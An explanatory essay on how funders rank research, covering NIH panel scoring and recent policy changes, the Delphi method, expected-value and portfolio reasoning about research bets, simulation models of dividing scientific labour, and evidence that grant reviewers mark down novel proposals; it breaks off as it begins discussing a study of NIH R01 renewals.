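# Participatory priority setting for research agendas, and whether it picks the right bets

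## How a group scores and ranks research

An organisation that funds research usually has many more ideas to choose from than it can pay for, and the results that would show which ones deserved the money take years to arrive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, spends more than $30 billion a year on grants (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, *Choose Your Moments*, 2023), but most applicants get nothing. In September 2026 the agency reported more than 35,000 applications under review for a single funding round (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger and biomedical researcher who has served on NIH review panels, put the success rate at about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, down from about 20% in recent years, in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on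 vibes*. DrugMonkey blamed the drop largely on NIH paying for several years of a grant out of one year's budget.

Priority setting means deciding which research questions, agendas or projects get money and effort first. A research agenda is a connected programme of questions and methods that several people could pursue for years. Priority setting is participatory when the funder involves people beyond its own staff, such as outside experts, practitioners, patients or members of the public. Participation ranges from filling in one questionnaire to voting on where the money goes, so readers can infer little about who decides from the word "participatory". Government agencies and medical charities run such exercises, as do people working on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The organisers hope that a group will choose better than a single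 official would.

### The four steps, and who holds power at each

Whatever the exercise is called, someone collects the research options, someone chooses the criteria, a group scores the options against those criteria, and someone turns the scores into a decision. Different people may do each step.

A funder can collect options by writing the list itself, surveying a community, holding a workshop, or opening a call and taking whatever applicants send. Raw lists contain duplicates and items too vague to score, so an editor merges some entries and rewrites others. Few participants see this work, but it matters a good deal because nobody can vote for an idea that never reached the list. At NIH, applicants supply most of the options. In *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026), the heads of thirteen of the agency's institutes and centres wrote that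 NIH is shifting support towards projects that researchers propose themselves, though it also publishes topics it would like them to take up.

Raters judge ideas against set criteria. Common ones are importance (how much good would come from solving the problem), novelty (how far an idea departs from existing work) and feasibility (how likely a given team is to succeed with the money and time it has). Whoever picks the criteria partly determines the results. If the form asks about benefit to patients within ten years, basic biology will score low however fair-minded the raters are. Organisers also decide whether to fix the weights in advance, for example by counting importance double, or to let each rater weigh the criteria privately.

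Raters have real power when they score, but the organisers choose the raters. The organisers also decide what the raters see, whether they score alone or after discussion, and whether they learn each other's scores before committing to their own.

The simplest way to make the final decision is to average the scores, rank the options and fund them from the top down until the money runs out. The main flaw of averaging is that it hides disagreement. A funder can also treat the ranking as advice and depart from it to balance fields, regions or career stages, though the people who scored the options may then have little say.

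### Questions, agendas and proposals

The same four steps can produce three quite different kinds of list, depending on what people rank.

A broad question such as "Does poor sleep in middle age raise the risk of dementia?" has no research team, method or budget attached. A patient or family carer can judge how much the answer would matter as well as a professor can, which is one reason patient-led exercises tend to use broad questions. Raters have much less basis for judging whether the question is feasible, because that depends on who tries to answer it and how.

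An agenda on sleep and dementia would combine studies that track people's sleep for decades, animal experiments on how the sleeping brain clears waste, and trials of sleep treatments. Raters must judge whether the whole programme deserves years of effort from people who may not have joined it yet. Feasibility in the strict sense hardly applies, because an agenda has no fixed team, budget or deadline. Raters tend instead to estimate how much progress a stated amount of extra money or effort would produce, which the surveys in AI safety call tractability. Two raters may also take the same label to cover different work, in which case their scores do not measure the same thing.

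In a research proposal, a named team might ask for a stated sum to follow the sleep of 2,000 nurses for five years, with specified instruments and plan of analysis. Raters can check whether the sample is large enough and whether the team has done this kind of work before. The result is a decision on whether to fund that team.

A high rank at one level does not guarantee a high rank at the next level down. A group may agree that the sleep question matters most and still find that every proposal to answer it has a weak design. Two excellent proposals may duplicate each other, so the second adds little once the first is funded. Different people also make the decisions at different levels. Carson and colleagues point out that Congress and the executive branch play a large part in dividing NIH's money among broad research areas, while panels of scientists judge projects within those areas. A panel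 that reviews sleep proposals has no means of recommending more of the budget for dementia and less for asthma.

### How an NIH panel arrives at a score

Much of the research on peer review concerns how NIH ranks proposals. The agency sorts applications by subject and sends them to panels called study sections. Each panel has about twenty members, according to Carson and colleagues, and most are scientists from outside the federal government (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Each application goes to at least three members. Before the meeting, these assigned reviewers write separate critiques and enter preliminary scores, as described in NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026).

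NIH's *Scoring Guidance* (2013) uses a scale from 1 to 9, where lower is better: 1 is exceptional, 2 outstanding, 3 excellent, 4 very good, 5 good, 6 satisfactory, 7 fair, 8 marginal and 9 poor. The most important score is for overall impact, which is the reviewer's judgment of how likely the project is to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field.

Alongside it, the assigned reviewers score particular qualities of the application. They used to give separate scores for five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment (the institution and its facilities). NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* changed this for most research project grants with due dates from 25 January 2025 onwards. It keeps the five criteria, which federal regulations require, but groups them into three factors. Reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for importance of the research,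 which covers significance and innovation, and another for rigor and feasibility, which covers approach. They don't score expertise and resources, which combines investigators and environment, but they judge whether the team and institution are adequate for the project and must explain any gap.

The agency wanted to simplify the process and stop general reputation from swaying the result. Under the old form, two of the five scores rated the applicants and the place they worked, so a famous laboratory could score well on those two before the reviewer considered its idea. Reviewers still know whose application they are reading, and the third factor still affects their view of overall impact, so the change limits the influence of reputation but doesn't remove it.

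No formula connects the factor scores to the overall score. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, guidance for applicants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, explains that reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. For example, important work that isn't innovative can earn an exceptional score because the field cannot move forward without it. When feasibility is in doubt, NIH also asks reviewers to consider whether the chance of a major advance makes up for the doubt. Each reviewer therefore weighs novelty against feasibility privately, and the form does not record how much weight each received. DrugMonkey suspects that nearly every reviewer, knowingly or not, often shades the component scores towards the "fund" or "don't fund" they mean to convey.

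NIH panels normally discuss about half of the applications, those with the best preliminary scores. In October 2025 a lapse in federal funding forced the cancellation of many panel meetings, and NIH cut the share to roughly a third to clear the backlog. The May 2026 round then set a record of 33,640 applications. The agency expected the January 2027 round to exceed that by a wide margin, and in September it extended the cut to that round. Applications in the middle third are now labeled "competitive but not discussed". They get no final score, but the applicants receive the three written critiques, and staff may still recommend the work for funding, according to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as "Competitive But Not Discussed" During Review* (2026). The bottom third is labeled "not competitive and not discussed". For about two-thirds of applications, then, only the three assigned reviewers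 have scored or written about the work in detail.

At the meeting, members with a conflict of interest leave the room before the group discusses the application concerned. The primary reviewer presents it and leads the discussion. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, an archived guide for applicants, panels take applications in order of preliminary score, which helps members score consistently. The assigned reviewers may change their minds during the discussion. They then enter their final scores where the others can see them, and every member, assigned or not, privately gives a whole-number score from 1 to 9.

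NIH averages the votes, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. If twelve members of a panel of twenty vote 2 and eight vote 3, the average is 2.4 and the final score is 24. Scores range from 10 (best) to 90 (worst). Many applications also receive a percentile, which ranks them against other applications. Neither number shows how much the members disagreed, although under the temporary rules the written summary includes a sentence on the degree of consensus.

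### From the score to the grant

Programme staff at the relevant institute read the panel's scores and critiques and draft a funding plan. An advisory council carries out a second review, and the institute's director makes the final funding decisions.

Until recently the director's choice mostly followed the panel's ranking. Carson and colleagues describe a system that funded proposals in order of score until the budget ran out, with exceptions about 5% of the time. Around half of the institutes used a payline, a cutoff score or percentile within which they would normally fund an application. NIH (2025) ended this practice in November 2025, barring institutes from relying on paylines from the January 2026 council round onward. They must now consider the whole peer review, including the critiques, along with the agency's mission, the spread of topics, investigators' career stage, geographic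 balance and available funds.

Officials disagree with some of their reviewers about how much this changes. Adams and colleagues present the policy as writing down what many institutes already did, and several of the directors expect little difference in practice. In an NIH webinar on the strategy, Karl Malik of the diabetes institute told researchers that "we are no longer focusing on a single score" (NIH, 2026). DrugMonkey looked up which applications from one recent panel had won grants. Few had, despite the strong scores the blogger remembered, and some of the winners had scores that could not have been outstanding by past standards. This evidence covers one panel and relies on memory, and the blogger says the institute has funded lower-ranked applications for decades. The small number of awards does fit the tighter budget. By the same account, the percentile at which NIH funded nearly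 everything fell to 4, from about 9 in earlier years.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further and stop reporting final scores. Panels would vote as before and the agency would still compute the average, but applicants, staff, directors and advisory councils would learn only whether an application fell in the top quarter ("most competitive"), in the next quarter ("competitive") or in the half that the panel did not discuss. The working group behind the proposal argued that scores are estimates with limited ability to distinguish between good applications, and that a precise-looking number draws attention away from the critiques. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) answered that scores can still separate the top of a group from the bottom, even if they may not separate two neighbours in the ranking. The society warned that hiding scores would turn peer review into an eligibility screen and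 give administrators more influence. Public comment closed on 13 October 2026.

Both sides accept the same votes from the same scientists but disagree about the last of the four steps. Others want a role in that step too. In May 2026 the White House proposed rules that would give political appointees final approval of federal research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, *Scientific American*).

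### The Delphi method

NIH reviewers argue in front of one another, and a senior or forceful member can sway the others. The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts exchange views without meeting. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and each rates the items alone. The coordinator then returns a summary, usually the median rating and the spread for each item, often with participants' anonymous reasons. Everyone rates again, and the exercise stops after a set number of rounds or once the ratings settle. Organisers often set a threshold beforehand, for instance that 70% of the experts must rate an item 7 or higher out of 9 before it counts as a priority. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds without losing face, but they can still drift towards the median merely because they have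 seen it, and so reach close agreement without learning anything new. The coordinator, who writes the summaries and often drops items between rounds, has more influence than the participants may realise.

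## What makes a research bet the right one

A panel of experts can agree closely on a ranking and still choose badly. Judging its ranking requires a definition of a good choice that doesn't depend on how sure the panel was or how the research happened to turn out.

### Sound bets and lucky ones

In the 1920s and 1930s geologists had strong reasons to doubt Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had drifted apart. Geophysicists had offered apparently rigorous proofs that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory anyway, and decades later new evidence convinced the field that continents move. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher counts their persistence as good for geology, even if du Toit went against the evidence available at the time.

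Suppose du Toit had asked a funder in 1930 for money to study continental drift. Whether the funder should have said yes depends on how likely the theory looked then, how much a proof would have been worth, and what else the money could have bought. The theory's later success can't settle the question, because nobody could see it at the time. Historians seldom write about theories that failed, but a funder who backed a hundred theories with equally poor prospects would have paid mostly for failures.

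In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Shahar Avin says a project has merit if people predict beforehand that it will have a high impact, and has impact if it produces important findings. A project can have either one without the other. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that nobody can identify a breakthrough until it has happened, although some features visible in advance make one more likely.

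The right bet is a sound one, whether or not it pays off. A bet is sound if, given what the funder knew or could cheaply have found out at the time, no other use of the same money could be expected to add more value to the whole set of funded work. A single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a bet was sound, so judging the method that picked it takes the results of many bets.

The definition leaves open what counts as value. A cancer charity may count years of life, while a physics agency may count discoveries that other physicists build on. Avin counts findings that eventually contribute to people's wellbeing. Two raters with different aims can make different choices based on the same facts without either being mistaken, so a funder has to decide on the aim before anyone scores.

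### Expected value

To find the expected value of a bet, multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

The expected value of an idea that either works or yields nothing is its chance of success times its payoff. Suppose idea A has a 60% chance of a payoff of 10, and idea B has a 5% chance of a payoff of 200. A's expected value is 0.60 × 10 = 6 and B's is 0.05 × 200 = 10. If they cost the same, B is the better bet.

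B will usually look like the worse bet afterwards. A succeeds while B fails 57% of the time, both fail 38% of the time, and B succeeds only 5% of the time. B is a long shot, an idea with a low chance of success and a very large payoff if it works, and its advantage becomes visible only when a funder makes many such bets. Twenty ideas like A would return 120 on average and never more than 200. Twenty independent ideas like B would return 200 on average. There is about a 64% chance that at least one of them would succeed, which is enough to match the best possible return from the twenty As, and about a 36% chance that the funder would get nothing.

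A researcher may sensibly judge a bet differently from a funder, who can look at the average result across hundreds of grants. Someone whose salary depends on winning the next grant gets one or two bets, and taking one with a 95% chance of having nothing to report could end their career. Franzoni and Veugelers describe breakthrough research as especially risky for scientists in such posts.

The comparison also depends heavily on B's chance of success, which people find hard to estimate. B beats A only if that chance is above 3%. If the raters estimate 5% and the true chance is 2%, B is worth only 4 and they have chosen wrongly. The same three-point error about A, with a true chance of 57%, lowers its value only from 6 to 5.7. Halving B's payoff to 100 would also reverse the ranking. Most scoring forms ask for neither a probability nor a payoff. A 1-to-9 feasibility scale has no obvious way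 to record the difference between 5% and 2%, although the choice may depend on it.

### Most of the payoff comes from a few projects

Most research projects return little, and a few return a great deal. In the sets of innovations that Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, the top 10% earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Most drug projects and new companies fail, and most patents have little apparent market value, according to *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

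Scientific papers follow the same pattern. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian conference on AI. They averaged 6.5 citations each, but half had two or fewer, and the top 1%, about ten papers, held 27% of the total. At ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture, the ten most-cited papers of 2017 made up 18% of the programme and drew 75% of its citations, according to *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025). Citations measure attention, not value. Both counts also leave out rejected and unfinished work, most of which probably drew little attention, so the spread across everything researchers tried may be wider still.

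Because a few projects produce much of the value, a funder's failure rate is a poor guide to its judgment. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that evaluators should look at a programme's few big successes and not mark it down for numerous failures. A method that sorts ordinary projects accurately but rejects the best few can lose a large part of the total value. A selection committee at the Brazilian conference would have lost more than a quarter of the citations by rejecting only those ten papers.

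Luck also plays a larger part than people often expect. Scherer and Harhoff found returns so skewed that the total return from even a large collection of projects varies substantially. If two funders with identical judgment each back twenty ideas like B, one may get nothing, which happens 36% of the time, and the other may get 400 or more, which happens 26% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the totals would conclude that the second funder had better judgment.

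B is a good bet because its payoff is 200, not because it is unlikely to succeed, and someone has to argue for that figure. Foster and colleagues, cited by Franzoni and Veugelers, found that research into unexplored chemical relationships was more likely than safer work to have high impact, but failed so often that its expected reward was small. Wang and colleagues, cited in the same review, found that papers citing new combinations of journals had a higher average number of citations as well as a wider spread. The two results concern different kinds of novelty, and a funder can't assume that either one holds for the idea it is considering.

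### Learning from failure and paying in stages

The A and B example assumes that a failed project is worth nothing, which is often too harsh. A failed project can save other groups from trying a method that doesn't work, and it can leave behind data or trained people. If a failed B produced information worth 1, B's expected value would rise from 10 to 10.95. How much a failure teaches depends on the design. A well-run trial that finds no effect rules something out, but a trial too small to detect an effect teaches nothing. The value of a null result also depends on whether it matters to anyone, and many true ones don't.

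A funder can gain much more by paying in stages. Suppose idea B costs 12 to carry out in full. Its expected value is 10, so funding it outright loses 2 on average. Now suppose a pilot costing 1 would give a promising result one time in five, and that every project destined to succeed would pass it. A project that passes then has a 25% chance of success, because the same 5% of successes now fall within the 20% that passed. It is worth 0.25 × 200 = 50, and the remaining work costs 11. The funder pays that 11 only after a promising pilot, so the plan as a whole is worth

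−1 + 0.20 × (50 − 11) = 6.8

The bet now gains 6.8 instead of losing 2, although the idea itself is no better. The small first grant buys an option, the right but not the obligation to continue. The option keeps some of its value even if the pilot sorts projects badly. If the pilot wrongly rejected half of the projects that would have succeeded, and still passed one in five of all projects, the plan would be worth 1.8.

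With staged funding, raters should therefore ask at the start whether a pilot is cheap and whether its result could change the next decision. A pilot that meets both conditions can be worth funding even if the project's prospects of final success are poor.

The gain disappears if the funder won't stop projects that look bad or stops ones it should continue. NIH's most common grant, the R01, works partly as a first stage because its holders can apply for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), whose study Franzoni and Veugelers review, found that grants whose early results reflected more risk-taking had renewal rates 4% to 9.5% lower. Some of those projects may have deserved to end. But reviewers who count a risky project's scattered early results against it will tend to give up options where they are most valuable.

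### Why the best set isn't a list of the best ideas

Ranking ideas one at a time and funding from the top assumes that each idea's value stays the same whatever else gets funded. Suppose two projects each have a 60% chance of finding a treatment but depend on the same unproven theory, so they succeed or fail together. Funding both still gives a 60% chance. Replacing one of them with an independent project that has only a 15% chance raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 66%, even though a ranking by individual merit would put that project last.

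Kitcher made a similar argument about people. He imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. Each has a better chance of finding it with X-ray crystallography than by guessing and building models, so they all choose crystallography. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, and they are still working on the problem. Their choices were individually reasonable but left the community worse off than if some of them had built models.

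To find the best split, Kitcher gives each method a return function, p(n), the chance that it delivers the answer when n people work on it. The chance rises as people join, then levels off at a ceiling that reflects how good the method is. One of the forms he considers is

p(n) = P(1 − e^(−kn))

where P is the ceiling and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. If two methods have the same k, and N people are available, the community does best by putting

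n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) / 2k

of them on the better method. With ten people, ceilings of 60% and 20%, and k = 0.3, this comes to about seven, leaving three for the weaker method. Splitting pays whenever ln P₁ − ln P₂ is less than kN. In words, it pays when there are many workers, when a few people can get most of what a method has to offer, or when the methods are close in promise. If one method is far better and the workforce is small, everyone should work on it.

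Suppose ten researchers working on agenda X would have a 60% chance of success. If three of them move to an independent agenda Y, the remaining seven still have a 55% chance, because the last few added little, and the three have a 15% chance on Y. The move lowers X's chance of success by 5 percentage points, but Y succeeds in 15% of the 45% of cases in which X fails, which adds 6.75 points. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds therefore rises from 60% to 61.75%.

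The gain is small, and it depends on how the two agendas relate. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances add up and the split gives 70%. If Y could work only in cases where X worked anyway, the split would give 55%, which is worse than leaving everyone on X. Even if the agendas are independent, Y needs a chance above about 11% to justify its three people. So a funder deciding on Y has to know whether it would succeed where X fails, as well as how likely it is to succeed, and scoring X and Y separately doesn't show how their successes overlap.

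The researchers might not stay where the funder wants them, either. Kitcher supposes that scientists want a prize, which everyone who used the winning method has an equal chance of collecting. Each of the three people on Y then has about a 5% chance of the prize. Any of them who moved to X would have nearly 7%, so people would tend to leave Y. Kitcher shows that in other cases the desire for credit spreads people out better than a pure love of truth would, sometimes almost ideally. But if a method needs a critical mass, one person who switches to it achieves nothing alone, and a large community can get stuck on one approach. He suggests that a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once may get it unstuck. A funder could do the same by paying for a whole team on Y.

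### Later models and their critics

Scientists usually give credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and almost none to those close behind. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this custom helps allocate effort efficiently among research programmes. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the argument assumes findings will hold up when others repeat the work. Many don't, and a rule that rewards only the first discoverer discourages people from checking.

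Kitcher and Strevens both had in mind races towards a single answer. Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) models the more common case, in which many groups study a broad topic and one discovery doesn't end the work. It simulates a landscape of about 10,000 squares. Each square is a way of studying the topic, and its height is the importance of what a scientist would find there. The landscape is flat except for two hills, and the simulated scientists see only the squares near them.

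In Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation, "followers" prefer squares that others have already explored, and "mavericks" avoid them. A community of 400 followers covered 17% of the important squares in 1,000 rounds, whereas 400 mavericks covered 90% in 200 rounds. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised coverage to 28% after 500 rounds, partly because the mavericks opened up areas that followers then explored. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of the two would be ideal in many fields.

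Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the code for two of the three search strategies, including the one for the independent scientists who served as a baseline. Groups of ten of those scientists had taken 6,075 rounds on average to find both peaks, while ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a slope took 249. They also found that some communities with a single strategy could outperform a mixture, and concluded that the benefit of dividing the work depends on features of the landscape that may be unknowable. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original finding that mavericks alone do best to implausible modelling choices, and built another model in which mixing explorers and followers helps, but only under certain conditions.

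Avin added a central funder to the model, so that scientists work only while they hold a grant. The funder can judge only proposals that resemble past projects, and under peer review it chooses the most important of these. Over fifty simulated years on large landscapes, peer review produced less important work than choosing at random, because it kept funding projects similar to past ones. A funder that could see every project's true importance did at least as well as any other. Peer review improved when Avin let reviewers judge less familiar proposals, so its advantage depends on how wide a range of proposals they can judge.

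*Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto 2023) argues that Avin's assumptions favour the lottery. Scientists who lose a competition disappear from Avin's model, and newcomers replace them at random points on the landscape, which brings in a constant supply of unfamiliar ideas. Real newcomers mostly train in existing laboratories. Sakamoto let scientists stay for a while without a grant and added baseline funding, a small, equal sum for everyone. Peer review combined with baseline funding then outperformed peer review combined with a lottery in many situations. The best balance depended on how easily outsiders could enter the field.

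Funders can't use these models to work out how to split a budget, and Avin warns against using a single idealised model to shape policy directly. The models' results change with assumptions about who enters a field and how much reviewers know, and few people have measured either. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a more recent simulation of how researchers learn from one another, also found that very restrictive selection of theories reduces diversity and long-term exploration, but its simulated researchers can hold only one theory at a time. How much to diversify depends on the field, but the strongest argument for diversifying is the simple one that each extra person adds less to a crowded approach, and an independent approach can succeed where the crowded one fails.

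### Three tests for a priority-setting method

If the right bet is one that was sound when it was made, a funder needs a way to check whether its method tends to pick such bets. It can ask three questions about any method, whether an NIH panel, a Delphi exercise or an online vote.

If a priority-setting process picks good bets, the ideas it scores higher should turn out better on average, by a measure the funder chose beforehand. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) offers a useful model for testing this. For a tool that spots biomedical topics about to grow, Gracia proposes fixing the date, the list of candidates, the rule for judging success and the comparison with chance before anyone can know the outcome. This matters because choosing the best combination of methods after seeing its results gave 88 hits, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. Funders also rarely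 learn what would have become of the ideas they rejected, so if only high scorers get money, the results can't show whether low scorers would have done just as well.

Expert review takes applicants' and reviewers' time, so it has to do better than a simple rule, such as drawing lots among competent proposals or funding whoever has the best record. The choice of comparison can change the verdict. On past data, Gracia's tool named twenty topics a year for six years, or 120 picks. In 85 of them, the topic's literature at least tripled within three years and reached 100 papers a year. Some topics were picked in more than one year, so these 85 hits cover only 63 different topics. Random picks from all the topics in the database would have averaged 1.8 hits, which makes the tool look 47 times better than chance. Random picks from the tool's own list of eligible candidates would have averaged 26.7,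 which makes it look about three times better. Gracia developed the tool with the outcomes already known, so the fair trial will come when its sealed predictions fall due in 2029 and 2030. For a grant panel, the fair comparison is with random choice among the proposals that pass a basic check, because no one suggests funding the rest.

A method can predict success well and still choose a poor portfolio. Allocating researchers by scores that ranked X and Y perfectly by their chance of success would put all ten on X. An evaluator therefore has to look at everything the method funded and ask whether the projects would fail for the same reasons, whether any could have a very large payoff, and whether the same money could have bought a set with a higher expected value. Counting successes doesn't answer these questions, because twenty ideas like A will nearly always produce more successes than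 twenty ideas like B.

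## Novelty, and whether reviewers mark it down

If reviewers tend to mark down new ideas, the projects they choose will lean towards familiar work, however carefully they score each one. Researchers often complain that grant panels do this, although NIH asks its reviewers to count innovation in a proposal's favour. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies define novelty differently and examine different decisions.

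### How researchers measure novelty

Researchers can measure novelty, or how far an idea departs from existing work, by asking experts, but *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) notes that experts with different knowledge and experience see novelty differently. Most studies of peer review instead calculate novelty, assuming that new work usually combines existing knowledge in ways nobody has tried.

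One method measures a paper's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that have never appeared together on an earlier paper. The keywords can come from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, where professional indexers label papers with terms from a fixed list of medical subject headings. A paper with 12 terms has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 11 of them are new, its novelty is 11/66, or about 17%. Another method gives a higher score to a paper that cites journals which other papers seldom cite together.

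Both methods work on thousands of documents, but they are crude. A fixed list has no term for a concept that nobody has named yet. A combination may be new because it makes no sense, so a high score does not indicate quality. Whether something counts as new also depends on the comparison, since a technique can be new to an applicant, or to the panel judging the application, after other fields have used it for years.

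Novelty also differs from risk, which is uncertainty about whether a project will succeed. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give two examples. The first is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's proposal in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which medical opinion had blamed on stress and acid for decades. The idea was very new, but testing it was fairly simple. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed it himself to show that it caused gastritis. The second is Judah Folkman's early research on how tumours grow their own blood vessels. Other scientists thought his findings uncertain and hard to build on, and few took them up for more than a decade. By then, follow-up work may still have been risky, but it no longer counted as new.

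### An experiment with 150 medical proposals

The best-known experiment on novelty in grant review took place at a large US medical school. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues reported it in a 2012 working paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, and a 2016 journal article, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*.

The school wanted ideas for tackling an endocrine disease, probably type 1 diabetes, judging by the wording of the scoring form. The university's president emailed an open call, which drew 150 proposals, 72 of them from inside the university. Applicants were asked for hypotheses and approaches and did not need preliminary data. Each proposal had a single author and ran to about six pages. The 12 best won $2,500 each, and their topics shaped a second competition for $1 million in grants.

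Boudreau and colleagues invited 180 of the school's most-published researchers to act as evaluators, and 142 took part. Roughly a third had published on the disease, a third had written papers with someone who had, and a third had no link to it. The organisers randomly sorted the proposals into ten blocks of 15 and randomly assigned each evaluator one block. This produced 2,130 pairings of evaluator and proposal, or about 14 evaluators for each proposal. Evaluators didn't know whose proposals they were reading or who else was scoring them. Working alone, they rated each proposal from 1 to 10, with 10 the best, for its likely impact on the disease's care, patients or research. They also rated how feasible the research was.

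A librarian assigned each proposal an average of about 12 keywords, and the team checked every pair of keywords against about 22 million PubMed papers. In the average proposal, 16% of the pairs were new. About a tenth of proposals had no new pairs, and the highest share was 47%.

In the working paper, proposals scored 0.24 points lower for each standard deviation (about 11 percentage points) of added novelty. Boudreau and colleagues calculated that this would lower a proposal's rank by about seven places among the 150, or 4.5 percentiles, on average. Seven places matter a good deal if a funder backs one proposal in eight, but hardly at all if it backs half. The organisers had encouraged unconventional proposals, so the evaluators had some reason to think the school wanted new ideas.

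The correlation between novelty and score was only −0.06, so a funder looking at the raw scores would hardly have noticed the penalty. Proposals with more keywords scored higher and also tended to contain a larger share of new keyword pairs, which hid part of the effect. The penalty is clearer when comparing proposals with the same number of keywords.

### What changed between the two versions

The working paper and the article use the same scores but differ on several points that affect how much weight the finding can bear.

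| | 2012 working paper | 2016 article |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings behind the main estimate | All 2,130 | 689, from applicants inside the university |
| Scale of novelty | Share of keyword pairs that are new | Percentile rank from least to most novel |
| Main estimate | 2.21 points lower per unit of novelty | 2.67 points lower for the most novel than for the least |
| Estimate with no adjustments | 1.53 lower, statistically significant | 0.25 lower, not significant |
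| Shape | Close to a straight decline, slightly steeper at the top | Scores rise at first, then fall for the most novel fifth |
| Test of perceived feasibility | Yes | No |

The two main estimates use different scales. For a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty, the article's estimated penalty is roughly 0.8 points, about three times the working paper's 0.24. Part of the difference comes from the choice of applicants. When the working paper's analysis covered only applicants from inside the university, the estimated penalty was about 50% larger.

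Boudreau and colleagues based their main estimate only on inside applicants, because they could look up those people's publications and citations. The penalty for novelty generally grew with each further adjustment for signs of quality. They take this as evidence that hidden weaknesses don't explain the penalty, because the adjustments should have shrunk it if novel proposals were simply weaker.

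The argument is reasonable, but the article's estimate depends heavily on its adjustments for topic, number of keywords, length, references, figures and the author's record. Novelty varies only between proposals, so extra evaluators don't add information about it as extra proposals would. At about 14 evaluators per proposal, the 689 pairs of evaluator and proposal probably involve only about 50 proposals. With so few proposals, that many adjustments can nearly identify each one. The working paper's smaller estimate, which covers all 150 proposals, is the safer guide to the size of the penalty.

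If the article is right, evaluators liked a little novelty and marked down only the proposals that departed furthest from existing work. Review would then penalize the few proposals that a funder seeking breakthroughs might most want to see.

### Why experts close to the topic scored lower

Because the organisers assigned evaluators at random, the experiment gives firmer evidence about how evaluators' characteristics affected scores than about how proposals' characteristics did. Evaluators who had never published on the disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues compared the keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own papers. Moving from the closest match to the most distant raised the score by about 1.1 points, or 0.86 after adjusting for how generous each evaluator was.

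Boudreau and colleagues found that proposals scored higher when they were unfamiliar to the individual evaluator, but lower when they were unfamiliar to the whole field. They think that specialists notice more flaws, and that everyone struggles to judge ideas outside what the field knows. They looked for signs of self-interest, such as specialists marking down close rivals with new ideas, and found none. When they ranked the proposals using only the score from the evaluator whose expertise was closest to each, the average proposal moved about 32 places. Choosing reviewers from one part of a field can evidently change a ranking far more than the novelty penalty does, although some of that movement is noise from relying on one person.

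Real panels may behave differently. The article cites Danielle Li's study of NIH committees, which found that proposals citing a committee member's work were more likely to win funding. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are, so personal and professional ties could outweigh specialists' tendency to judge more strictly.

### How much of the penalty is about feasibility

Evaluators may mark down a new idea because they doubt that anyone could carry it out. The working paper tested this by comparing proposals that the same evaluator had rated equally feasible. The estimated novelty penalty fell from 2.21 to 1.70, so perceived feasibility explained 23% of it.

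The other 77% isn't necessarily prejudice, since an evaluator may have thought a new idea feasible but unlikely to help patients. The feasibility ratings are also an imperfect test. Each evaluator gave both scores, which were closely correlated (0.69), so someone who disliked a proposal may have marked it down on everything. Even so, the result counts against the view that doubts about execution account for most of the resistance to new ideas. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) attributes the bias in grant selection partly to an undue fixation on feasibility and partly to the limits of reviewers' knowledge, but in this experiment feasibility explains only a minority of the effect.

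Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals were, so they couldn't show that the penalty was a mistake. They acknowledge that novel work may do worse on average. They cite Lee Fleming's research on patents, which found that new combinations of technology were less successful on average but varied more in their success, and produced breakthroughs. An evaluator who marked down novel proposals could therefore have been right about their average success and still have steered the school away from its best chance of a large success.

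### Risky grants and novel grants at NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied actual funding decisions in a much larger sample, the renewal of NIH's R01 grants. They followed 103,164 grant cycles, or rounds of funding, that began between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45% of them. They then asked whether NIH renewed riskier work less often.

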